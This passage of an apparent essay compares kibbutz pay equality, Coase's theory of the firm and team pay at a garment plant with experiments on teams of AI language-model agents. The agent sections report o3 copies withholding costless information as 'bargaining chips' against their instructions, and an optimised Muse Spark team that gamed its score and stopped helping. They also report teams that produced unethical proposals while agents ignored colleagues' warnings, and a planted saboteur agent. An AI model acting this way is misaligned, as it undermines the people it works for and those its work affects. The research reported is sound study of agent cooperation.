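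Abramitzky tested this with a sample of Israelis whom the national statistics office had traced from the 1983 census to the 1995 census. Over a fifth of the kibbutz members left between the two censuses, a period when all kibbutzim still shared equally. Those with at least a high-school education were 9.8 percentage points more likely to leave than those without, and members in skilled occupations were also more likely to leave. In the city, leavers earned more than similar people who had grown up there. Educated people also tended to leave other villages, but the pattern was stronger in kibbutzim. A review of Abramitzky's later book, *The Mystery of the Kibbutz*, points out that the census years cover only part of the kibbutz's history.

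Kibbutzim discouraged members from leaving in several ways. Members had no savings of their own and could not inherit from their parents. Only residents could use the shared swimming pools and tennis courts. For many years kibbutzim discouraged higher education, and when they began to allow it, they favoured subjects such as agronomy over those more useful elsewhere, such as law. They also screened outsiders who wanted to join. Despite the screening, those who joined had been earning about 20% less before joining than people who stayed out.

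Shirking seems to have been less of a problem on kibbutzim than moral hazard theory suggests. In censuses from 1961 to 1995, kibbutz members worked longer hours than other Jewish Israelis. They lived beside the people they worked with and ate in the same dining hall, where gossip spread quickly. A veteran of the first kibbutz recalled that nobody said a word to one shirker, and that the atmosphere at dinner made him leave the next morning.

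But neighbours can observe the hours someone works more easily than their care or initiative. In a 2005 survey, members of kibbutzim that still shared equally rated their own kibbutz's work ethic lower than did members of kibbutzim that had introduced unequal pay, even among kibbutzim of similar wealth. Many able members had left by then, so equal pay may not fully explain the difference.

### Wealth against ideology

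In the early 1980s many kibbutzim borrowed heavily, often to enlarge members' homes so that children could move out of the communal children's houses. High inflation made the debts easy to repay. In 1985 the government acted to stop inflation, interest rates rose steeply, and some kibbutzim owed far more than they could pay. The damage to each kibbutz depended largely on when it had borrowed. Kibbutzim had previously guaranteed each other's debts, but a new regulation ended that, so each had to live on what it had left.

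The crisis made some kibbutzim poorer than others, almost as an experiment would, and whole groups faced the incentive. Many responded by abandoning equal pay. Abramitzky compared 184 kibbutzim and found that a one-standard-deviation increase in wealth raised the chance of keeping full equality from about 14% to 26%.

Ideology also raised the chance of full equality, from about 14% to 23% for kibbutzim that belonged to the more socialist of the two main movements. Wealth alone explained 14% of the variation in equality between kibbutzim, ideology alone 6%, and the two together 17%. Wealthier kibbutzim also lost fewer members, but Abramitzky found no sign that more socialist ones did.

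He concluded that economic forces mattered more than ideology, but his comparison probably understates ideology's effect. He measured ideology by a kibbutz's movement and its members' votes, which only roughly indicate how much people would give up for each other. All these communities also began with far more socialists than most villages have, so comparing them with each other can't show how much that contributed. Economic forces also changed ideology. Abramitzky, Ben-Porath and colleagues (2025), in *Economic Crisis and Disillusionment from Socialism*, found that the crisis turned members of the harder-hit kibbutzim away from socialism.

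A kibbutz's size had no detectable effect on whether it stayed equal. This is only weak evidence against Hanson's claim that value sharing weakens with scale, because even the largest kibbutz had little more than a thousand members, few enough for gossip to work.

### Schooling after the pay reforms

From 1998, some kibbutzim based members' pay on what similar workers earned elsewhere. According to *Investment in Schooling Responds to Changes in Returns*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, they still taxed members to support the old and the low-paid, but at rates far below the effective 100% of equal sharing. Abramitzky and Lavy report that in one kibbutz, where everyone had received 8,661 shekels a month, members with no more than a high-school education averaged 7,980 after the reform and those with a master's degree averaged 10,060.

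Education had thus become a way to earn more without leaving. In *How Responsive Is Investment in Schooling to Changes in Redistributive Policies*, Abramitzky and Lavy (2014) compared students in kibbutzim that reformed in different years. Students in kibbutzim that reformed earlier invested more in high-school education and later in further study. The effect came mainly from the kibbutzim that had changed pay the most, as one would expect if pay was the cause. In a 2011 version, they estimated that the reforms raised the share of students who completed high school by 3.3 percentage points. Boys responded more than girls, and most of the effect came from students whose parents had less education.

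Most of these students were born into their kibbutz, so they had not chosen it according to their ambition before the reform changed their prospects. Poorer kibbutzim were more likely to give up equality early, however, and hardship might itself affect schooling. Hardship seems less likely to explain why outcomes varied with the size of the reform, unless the kibbutzim that suffered most also changed pay the most.

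This is good evidence that incentives within the group still mattered to people raised under an ideology of sharing. The size of the response also shows that much of their schooling did not depend on pay. Nearly all kibbutz children went to high school even when education brought them no extra pay on the kibbutz. Some may have valued learning for itself or planned to leave, and those who already intended to work in the city had little reason to respond to the reform.

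### Why firms exist and why they stop growing

Firms make less effort than kibbutzim to give their members a common goal, but they too replace prices with instructions. An employee usually changes departments because a manager ordered the move, not because the new department outbid the old one. In 1937 the British economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets allocate resources well.

Coase answered that using a market has costs. A buyer has to find out prices, negotiate and write a contract for each exchange. An employment contract replaces many of these deals with one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits. But managing also has costs, and Coase expected them to rise as a firm took on more, because managers would make more mistakes in allocating resources. A firm should therefore grow until organising one more task inside costs as much as buying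 it from someone else.

Suppose a clothing company needs thirty jobs done, from cutting cloth to delivering dresses. Finding a supplier and agreeing on terms costs $20 per job, on top of the work itself. Managing the first job in-house costs $1, the second $2 and so on, as the manager's attention gets stretched. The company will do twenty jobs itself and buy the other ten from suppliers. If its workers shared the owner's goal and needed half as much managing, even the thirtieth job would cost only $15 to manage, and the company would do everything itself. If it had more than forty jobs, it would still buy some.

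A shared goal would therefore let firms grow larger, but scarce attention would still limit their size. Coase's theory bears on the first claim, that scarcity persists at higher levels, and partly on the second, because a firm that does too much itself gives its rivals an advantage. The theory is hard to test by comparing the costs of work inside and outside firms, because managers keep the jobs that are easiest to manage, and the jobs they contract out might have cost far more in-house.

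### Team pay in a garment plant

A garment plant in Napa, California, provides a closer test of what happens when people who have earned their own pay begin to share it. In the mid-1990s, retailers were pressing the company, Koret, for faster deliveries. Each sewing worker had specialised in one operation, such as attaching zips, and earned a piece rate for their own output. Over three years the plant moved them into teams, usually of six or seven, which made whole garments and earned a piece rate for the team's output, split equally among the members.

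In 2003 the economists Barton Hamilton, Jack Nickerson and Hideo Owan reported that productivity had risen by 14% on average, even though each worker now kept only a sixth or a seventh of what she added. If effort had responded only to pay, output should have fallen sharply.

Part of the difference between team workers and others came from selection, because workers could volunteer for the first teams and the most productive tended to join earliest. Hamilton and his colleagues could separate the effect of teamwork from workers' existing skill because they had records of the same people before and after joining. The gains were largest in the earliest teams and shrank as more of the plant switched. The first volunteers may have been unusually good at working together, a skill that had earned them little when each was paid for their own sewing.

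Working in teams gave people a reason to help each other. When half-finished skirts piled up at one machine, a colleague could help clear them, whereas someone on an individual piece rate would have lost money by stopping her own work. Slower workers could also learn from faster ones. Among teams with the same average ability, those with a wider range of ability produced more, which is consistent with such learning but also with the best workers having enough influence to make the whole team work faster.

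The result does not contradict Holmström's theorem, because Koret changed how people worked as well as how it paid them, and teammates sat close enough to notice and scold anyone who slowed down. Some free-riding may well have remained. For example, if cooperation had raised output by 25% and free-riding had then reduced it by 9%, the net gain would still have been about 14%.

Many of the most productive workers joined even though it lowered their earnings. They may have valued the companionship or variety enough to accept less money. But in kibbutzim, the most able members were the most likely to leave. Staying meant a much larger sacrifice for them, since it covered everything they earned and could last a whole career. A fast sewer gave up only part of her pay and could spend the rest as she liked.

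## Experiments on teams of AI agents

Experimenters can make AI agents much more alike in their values and starting memories than a manager could make the garment workers at Koret, who shared their pay. Ten copies of one language model respond alike to the same text, apart from some randomness, and an experimenter can give all ten the same instruction.

Even so, the copies may not share a goal. Telling a model to maximise the team's revenue doesn't guarantee that it will try to. Each copy also reads a different name, list of tasks and message history, so an urge to "finish my tasks" would give each copy a different goal, just as "that I keep running" did for copies 17 and 18. The results also date quickly, because most of the models tested come from 2025 and 2026 and developers have already released stronger ones.

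### Withholding what costs nothing to share

In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026) made helping as easy as they could. Ten agents, all copies of one model, work for an imaginary company over twenty rounds. Each agent holds ten of the 100 pieces of information. It always has two tasks, each needing four pieces, most of which other agents hold. A public directory lists which agents hold each piece. Agents can request pieces, send them and hand in finished tasks as often as they like, and they keep the pieces they send. A finished task adds $10,000 to the revenue of the agent that hands it in, while sending a piece earns and costs the sender nothing. The prompt tells every agent to cooperate and maximise the revenue of the whole system.

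The best policy is for each agent to ask for everything it lacks, send whatever others ask for and hand in finished tasks immediately. Requests in one round lead to finished tasks in the next, so ten copies with two tasks each at a time can finish about 200 tasks in twenty rounds. A simple program following this policy finished 204. Teams of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 79% of that, and teams of OpenAI's o3-mini averaged 50%. Teams of o3, a more capable OpenAI model, reached only 17%.

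A team could fail because its members are unwilling to share or because they are bad at asking. To separate these causes, Yadav and colleagues automated half of the exchange at a time. In one version, software sent every useful request, and the copies decided whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request truthfully, and the copies only had to ask for the right pieces and hand in their tasks. The table gives each team's output as a share of the 204 tasks, along with the effect of a bonus for sharing:

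| Model | Normal rules | Software sends requests | Software answers requests | Change in output with a sharing bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% | +1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% | −5% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% | +20% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46% | 70% | 75% | +47% |
| GPT-5-mini | 39% | 19% | 95% | +74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30% | 86% | 26% | +10% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% | +191% |
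| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% | +20% |

Gemini 2.5 Flash seems to have shared readily but requested poorly. Teams of o3 agents had trouble with sharing instead. They came close to the optimum once software answered their requests, so they could request the right things and finish a task.

The result for o3-mini is harder to explain, because its output fell from 50% to 17% when software made the requests. Better requests could not have made the team worse if this version measured only willingness. The number of automatic requests may have overwhelmed the model. Its copies handed in only 61% of the tasks for which they had all the information, compared with 95% under normal rules.

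The copies also wrote private notes about their plans. Yadav and colleagues searched these notes for phrases about withholding information, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first, and found such phrases in 39% of o3's notes, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 copy called a figure "a great bargaining chip". Such notes may not reveal why a model acted as it did, but they suggest that o3 deliberately withheld information and that o3-mini mostly did not.

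The pieces o3 tried to trade weren't scarce. Anyone could share a piece and still keep it, so its price should have been zero. A selfish copy of the model might still hope to exchange its pieces for others over twenty rounds, but that makes sense only if its teammates refuse to give theirs away. o3 may have picked up the habit of trading from human writing about business. The prompt may also have encouraged it by naming a company and displaying every copy's revenue. When Yadav and colleagues hid the revenues, along with public system messages and the copies' earlier notes, o3's output rose by 22% and GPT-5-mini's by 49%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell by 15%. Because they hid all of these at the same time, the revenue display may not have been the cause.

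The sharing bonus paid the sender $1,000 for each piece shared. At the start, a copy lacks on average 3.6 of the four pieces a task needs, so a finished task would also bring its teammates about $3,600. With the bonus, o3's output nearly tripled, from 34 tasks to 100, which is still half the optimum. An agent that was really trying to raise the group's revenue would not have needed the bonus. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 hardly responded to it, presumably because they already shared most of what others asked for.

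But information also helped. When Yadav and colleagues left the payoffs alone and spelled out the best policy, o3's output rose by 83% and GPT-5-mini's by 99%. GPT-5-mini gained more from this than from the bonus, so much of its trouble was probably that it had not worked out what to do. o3 gained more from the bonus, which suggests that motive mattered more. However, the comparison doesn't fully separate motive from information, because a copy can also learn from a bonus for sending that sending matters.

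When teams had twenty copies of a model instead of ten, the optimum rose to 400 tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 79% of the optimum to 73% and Claude Sonnet 4 from 65% to 51%, while DeepSeek-R1 finished no more tasks than it had with ten. This fits Hanson's expectation that coordination gets harder with scale. The larger teams had the same instruction and payoffs but more messages to read and more teammates to choose between, which could explain the decline without any change in motives.

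### When does helping pay?

In Yadav's experiment, a selfish agent had no direct reason to help or to refuse. Malenfant made agents give something up to help, and so could predict exactly when a selfish agent would stop helping. Each of two agents must choose an option in its own case, where one tempting option is secretly unsafe. An agent can spend its working time answering an easy question, which earns it 0.35, or give up an amount k to uncover the unsafe option in its partner's case and warn the partner. If both agents choose the right option, the pair earns 1, and the agent receives a share α of that.

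For the cleanest test, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always helped. The pair then succeeds if and only if the agent helps too. Helping earns the agent α − k and the easy question earns 0.35, so a selfish agent should help only when

α − k > 0.35, or α > 0.35 + k.

If k is 0.10, for example, the threshold is a share of 45%. An agent with a share of 40% would get 0.30 from helping and 0.35 from the easy question. It should therefore refuse, even though its help would earn the pair 1 and it would give up only 0.45 (k plus the 0.35 from the easy question). This is a form of moral hazard in which the agent chooses whether to help, rather than how much effort to make.

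Malenfant tested five models from 2026 at 67 combinations of share and cost, with 3,015 decisions per model. The table shows how often each of them helped:

| Model | When helping cost it privately | When both choices paid the same | When helping paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
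| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Sol and Nemotron-3 Ultra behaved almost exactly as the formula predicts. Neither helped in any of the 1,395 decisions where helping would have lowered its own payoff. Malenfant estimated the share at which each model began to help more than half the time, and these estimates differed from the predicted thresholds by an average of 0.013 for Sol and 0.024 for Nemotron.

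Opus 4.8 also switched close to the threshold, with an average error of 0.030. Further from the threshold, it helped in 15% of the decisions where helping would lower its payoff by 0.05 and in 59% of those where the loss would be larger. This is unusual, because people normally do less of something when they lose more by doing it. In its written explanations, Opus often computed the payoffs correctly and then put its partner's safety first, and it did this more often when the conflict between payoff and safety was larger.

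Miscalculation does not explain the generosity, since all five models identified the higher-payoff choice at least 99.7% of the time on separate questions. Fable 5 typically acknowledged that helping would lower its own payoff, then refused to let its partner make an unsafe choice. The word "unsafe" may have strongly influenced this, because developers train such models to avoid harm. Repeating the experiment with the hidden option described as unprofitable instead of unsafe would show how much of Fable's generosity depends on the label.

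### Two real players, and then ten

Malenfant also ran the game without a script, so both agents had to decide whether to help. They had equal shares, and each got an extra 0.15 if its own final choice was right, which normally required a warning from its partner. Each agent gets 0.65 − k if both help and 0.35 if neither does, so mutual help is better for both when k is below 0.30. But an agent whose partner helps anyway can answer the easy question and get 0.50, which is more than 0.65 − k when k is above 0.15. Two selfish agents would therefore stop helping when k is between 0.15 and 0.30, even though both would get more if they helped each other.

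In this range Sol mostly kept helping, 78% of the time at a cost of 0.20 and 80% at 0.25. Its help fell to 4% only when the cost reached 0.40. This behavior is much closer to what is best for the pair than to what is best for each selfish member, yet the same model had never made a sacrifice in the scripted version. Sol may have treated the pair's score as its goal. Or it may have predicted that an agent running the same model would choose as it did, which would have much the same effect as a shared goal.

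Fable 5 changed in the opposite direction. It helped 56% of the time when the cost k was 0, 6% of the time when it was 0.15, and never when it was 0.40. Its teams never succeeded. In the scripted version, the partner was certain to be saved if Fable helped and certain not to be if it refused. With a real partner, a warning might have made no difference. This may explain the change, but whatever the reason, the 97.9% in the table doesn't measure how generous Fable is in general.

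Larger groups make the uncertainty worse, because the team succeeds only if everyone chooses correctly. Suppose k is 0.10 and each of the other members helps with probability p. With n members, a selfish agent should help if

0.5pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.45.

In a pair, it needs to be 90% sure of its partner. In a group of ten, it needs to be 98.8% sure of each of the other nine. An agent that counts everyone's gains should help if

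0.15 + 0.5n·pⁿ⁻¹ > 0.45,

which requires only 30% confidence in a pair and 73% in a group of ten. A shared goal thus makes large teams much less fragile, but a member that expects little of its teammates may still be right not to bother.

When Malenfant increased the group from two members to ten, Opus 4.8's rate of helping fell from 90% to 15%. Sol's fell only from 100% to 96%, but even that small drop made its teams less successful. If ten members each choose correctly 96% of the time, all ten will do so only about two thirds of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66), and Sol's teams succeeded in 69% of their games.

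### Is a payoff in a prompt an incentive?

Volunteers in economics experiments keep the money they win, but when GPT-5.6 Sol's payoff is 0.55 instead of 0.50, only the number in the researcher's records changes. These payoffs are incentives only if the model has some goal that makes them matter.

The most obvious goal to attribute to Sol is doing what the prompt asks, and in the scripted version the prompt asked it to pursue its private payoff. A student can work out what a profit-maximising firm would charge without wanting any profit, and Sol may have been doing the same kind of exercise. If so, its refusals to help are evidence of careful obedience rather than selfishness.

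Economic theory applies to goals an agent is given as well as to its own. If a company instructs its purchasing agent to minimise costs and the agent obeys, a supplier can predict how the agent will respond to a discount. Malenfant's results support such predictions for Sol and Nemotron. They are much weaker evidence of what the same models would do if an instruction were vague, or if they had come to prioritise another goal over it.

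The agents also didn't always follow their stated objectives. Fable gave up private payoffs that its prompt had told it to pursue, while o3 bargained when its prompt had told it to maximise the group's revenue. Both probably brought habits or priorities from training. So an economist who reads only the prompt may misjudge an agent's incentives, expecting it to be more or less selfish than it is.

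An experimenter could test how much of the agent's behaviour comes from the instruction by asking it to maximise the pair's payoff instead of its own, while keeping all the numbers the same. If Sol then helped at every cost, its earlier refusals would have come from the prompt. Testing whether a model has goals beyond the prompt would be harder. The experimenter might offer something with real consequences, such as more computing time for a task the model is already doing, without telling the model whether to want it.

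Scores have firmer consequences when developers use them to change the agent. Malenfant let an optimiser repeatedly rewrite the instructions for Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 and keep versions that raised the team's score. Team success rose from 22% to 100%, but the share of agents that paid to uncover the hidden option fell from 51% to 0.3%. In this version of the game, the unsafe option always had the highest apparent value, and the new instructions told each agent to avoid that option and take the next best. Success dropped to 12.5% when Malenfant made the unsafe option unpredictable, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest value.

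This resembles selection more than an incentive, because the optimiser discarded low-scoring instructions whether or not Muse cared about the score. Rewarding the team as a whole produced agents that had stopped helping each other, though an observer who saw only the 100% success rate would have concluded that they were helping. Malenfant then changed the optimisation so that, whichever option was unsafe, agents got credit for uncovering information only when it improved the result. After this change, Muse's teams succeeded every time in all three versions, and every agent helped.

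### Pooling facts

The agents in TeamGym share one team payoff and gain nothing by keeping quiet. Park and colleagues took real questions about contracts, company filings, medical papers and software, and reduced the evidence for each answer to a set of facts that together settle the question but don't if any one is missing. They then gave all the facts to a single model, gave one fact to each member of a team using the same model, or gave the members of such a team the documents containing the facts.

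The study tested eight models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two sizes of the Chinese model Qwen3. Success rates fell by an average of 22.9 percentage points when the facts were split among a team instead of given to a single model, and by another 19.9 points when the team members had to find the facts in documents. Some of the second drop probably has little to do with teamwork, since a single model would also overlook facts in a long contract. The first drop is better evidence that teams communicate badly, because the single model and the team had the same facts.

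Part of the trouble was that members didn't know what to ask for. In many of the tests, one agent acted as coordinator, choosing who spoke and sending that member a question. When a single member held nearly all the facts, the coordinator often asked about only some of them and heard only about those. In the finance problems, two Qwen3 models did better when everyone spoke in turn about the whole problem than when a coordinator asked the questions. The difference was 18 points when each member held one fact and 31 points when one member held all but one of the facts. Most of that increase disappeared when Park and colleagues added the topics of the member's facts to the coordinator's question and told the member to cover each topic. Copy 18 has a similar problem, because if it doesn't suspect a forgery, it has no reason to ask copy 17 about one.

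Members with nothing useful to contribute also hurt team performance. In a set of tax problems, Park and colleagues gave documents to members who held none of the necessary facts. These members wrote messages about what they had read, and the team reached the right answer 21% of the time. When the researchers deleted those messages and changed nothing else, success rose to 69%. The members had no reason to mislead anyone, but their messages had confused the decision-maker or used up its attention.

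GPT-5.5 succeeded on 55% of a group of legal problems when messages were limited to 32 tokens (fragments of words), and on 79% when the limit was 128. Each extra token therefore added about a quarter of a percentage point on average, which is the shadow price of message length over that range. Raising the limit to 256 added nothing, so the shadow price had fallen to zero and some other constraint now mattered more.

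Agents also fail at hidden profiles, the tasks in which human groups tend to discuss what everyone already knows. In 2025, Li, Naito and Shirado built HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks, and tested 15 models on it. According to a summary by Babu, Kaur and colleagues (2026) in *Consilience*, groups often held all the evidence they needed but still agreed on a wrong answer, and larger or generally stronger models weren't reliably better at avoiding this. People may repeat familiar facts to seem competent. If the models have no such motive, then it isn't necessary for the failure, although it could still make the failure worse in people.

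Babu and colleagues improved the agents' discussions by adding a controller that manages them without answering the question itself. After each message, every agent reports how likely it thinks each answer is. The controller then decides whether the group needs a challenge, a clarification or more evidence. To get evidence, it calls on the agent that has spoken least, because that agent is most likely to know something the others haven't heard. The controller treats early confidence as a warning sign if the group hasn't learned much.

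Across 12 models, the controller produced better decisions than fixed turns or open discussion. Sometimes the teams beat groups in which every agent had all the evidence from the start, perhaps because a well-run discussion draws attention to the facts that matter. But the controller uses a lot of computing, because to judge one possible move it also generates the messages that the alternatives would have produced and prompts all the agents to update their views. The translators would have to take those hours from the same budget they use for translating.

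Teams can also learn to communicate. Park and colleagues trained a small Qwen model from 2024 by rewarding only the quality of the team's final answer. On finance questions for teams of four, its average score rose from 33.5% to 41.1%, although it had trained on such questions only in teams of two or three. The share of discussions in which every member spoke rose from 62.5% to 82.5%, even though the training did not directly reward participation. To find the source of the improvement, the researchers paired the trained model's discussions with the untrained model's final decisions, and the reverse. The trained model's discussions raised the score by about 7 points, while its final decisions made no clear difference.

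Other training transferred less well. A coordinator trained on ordinary contracts learned to consult every member. It kept doing so on questions about mergers, but its score on them rose only from 5.1% to 5.6%. Consulting everyone doesn't help much if the team can't make sense of the replies.

### What it costs to watch one's teammates

Hanson expects policing to take fewer resources than keeping everyone's values aligned. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (Heo, Kim and Suh, 2026) measures one downside of policing. Four agents, all using OpenAI's GPT-5.4 mini, cooked soup together in a video game while talking in a shared chat. In most of the games, a hidden instruction made one of them misbehave about 30% of the time. That agent might promise to do one job and do another, take over its teammates' jobs, or leave ingredients on distant tables. In half of the 720 games, the researchers told the other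 agents to work out who was causing any problem and confront them.

For each kind of misbehaviour, the teams named the right agent in at least 88% of games, but this often didn't help. Teams recovered best when they stated in the same message who was responsible and what had gone wrong, such as that the tomatoes were already in the pot. They usually did this for the agent that broke its promises. They did it much less often for the most damaging agent, which left ingredients in the wrong places, because none of its actions looked like a mistake on its own.

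The instruction to look for culprits helped in the most difficult case, but it cut the output of teams without a culprit by 37.5%. Agents that watched and questioned each other had less time to cook. If the instruction increased the soup made by a team with a culprit as much as it reduced the soup made by a team without one, it would be worthwhile only when more than half of all teams had a culprit.

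The members in this game couldn't punish or remove anyone, and the culprit ignored their complaints, so they could only work around it. Honeybees police with less effort, because they can destroy a worker's egg without discussing who laid it. The owner in Shulman's example could delete the bad cook and start another copy. The result is therefore better evidence of how suspicion burdens a group than of how policing works in general.

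### When dividing the work divides the goal

A team can also go wrong when nobody misbehaves and every member has the same training. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams that used the same model, mainly Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 from 2025. In ten of the twelve tasks, the agents acted as a consultancy and wrote a proposal for a client. The researchers based these tasks on real cases in which US agencies had accused companies of breaking the law. One client was a regional bank that wanted higher profits, which a real lender had pursued through discriminatory loans. In the other two tasks, agents wrote software to recommend news articles or to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

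The teams did better than single agents by the client's standards but worse by Anthropic's. Shen and colleagues graded the proposals from 1 to 7 on how well they followed Anthropic's published principles for training its models, and single agents scored 2.92 points higher than teams. Single agents also refused more requests, which earned them high marks for ethics, but the gap was still 2.27 points with refusals left out. Because the grader was a language model, the researchers also asked people to rate 74 proposals without knowing who had written them. On a scale from 0 to 1, people gave single agents an average of 0.72 and teams 0.38.

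Shen and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to how the teams divided their work. A single agent saw the whole plan and always considered whether it was ethical. In a team, agents with broad roles sometimes raised concerns, but those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without asking what it was for. The ethical problem resembled a hidden profile, since it became obvious only to someone who put the pieces together.

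But ignorance can't explain everything, because some agents noticed a problem and emailed their colleagues about it. The colleagues ignored the warnings and then left them out of later emails. In one software project, an agent devised a way to recommend as much misinformation as possible and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced program itself, but approved the plan without comment. Reviewers often just ran the existing tests, and adding simple reviews did not close the gap.

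One explanation is that the copies stopped sharing a goal once they had different roles. An agent told to produce financial projections has a task to finish, and a colleague's ethical objection gets in the way. If agents take their goals largely from instructions, then assigning roles creates conflicts within the group even though every member has the same training. Shulman's copies would avoid this only if each still cared more about the whole project than about its own part. The thousand translators would face the same risk because they need job titles to coordinate their work.

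An experimenter could test this by showing every member the full plan before the team submits it. If the members then object as a single agent does, they mainly lacked information before. If the agent responsible for the projections still goes along with the plan, its role has changed what it is trying to achieve.

The size of the gap also depends on the model. With Claude Opus 4.5, a later version, the teams' disadvantage shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1 in the consultancy tasks and almost vanished in the hospital task. It stayed at 0.14 in the news task, because single agents and teams had become more careful by the same amount. Two OpenAI models, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5-mini, had no consistent gap, although GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics even when it worked alone. The team's organisation made little difference to the gap for Opus 4.1, which the researchers tested in 90 consultancies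 of 3 to 16 agents, some with a strict hierarchy and some without.
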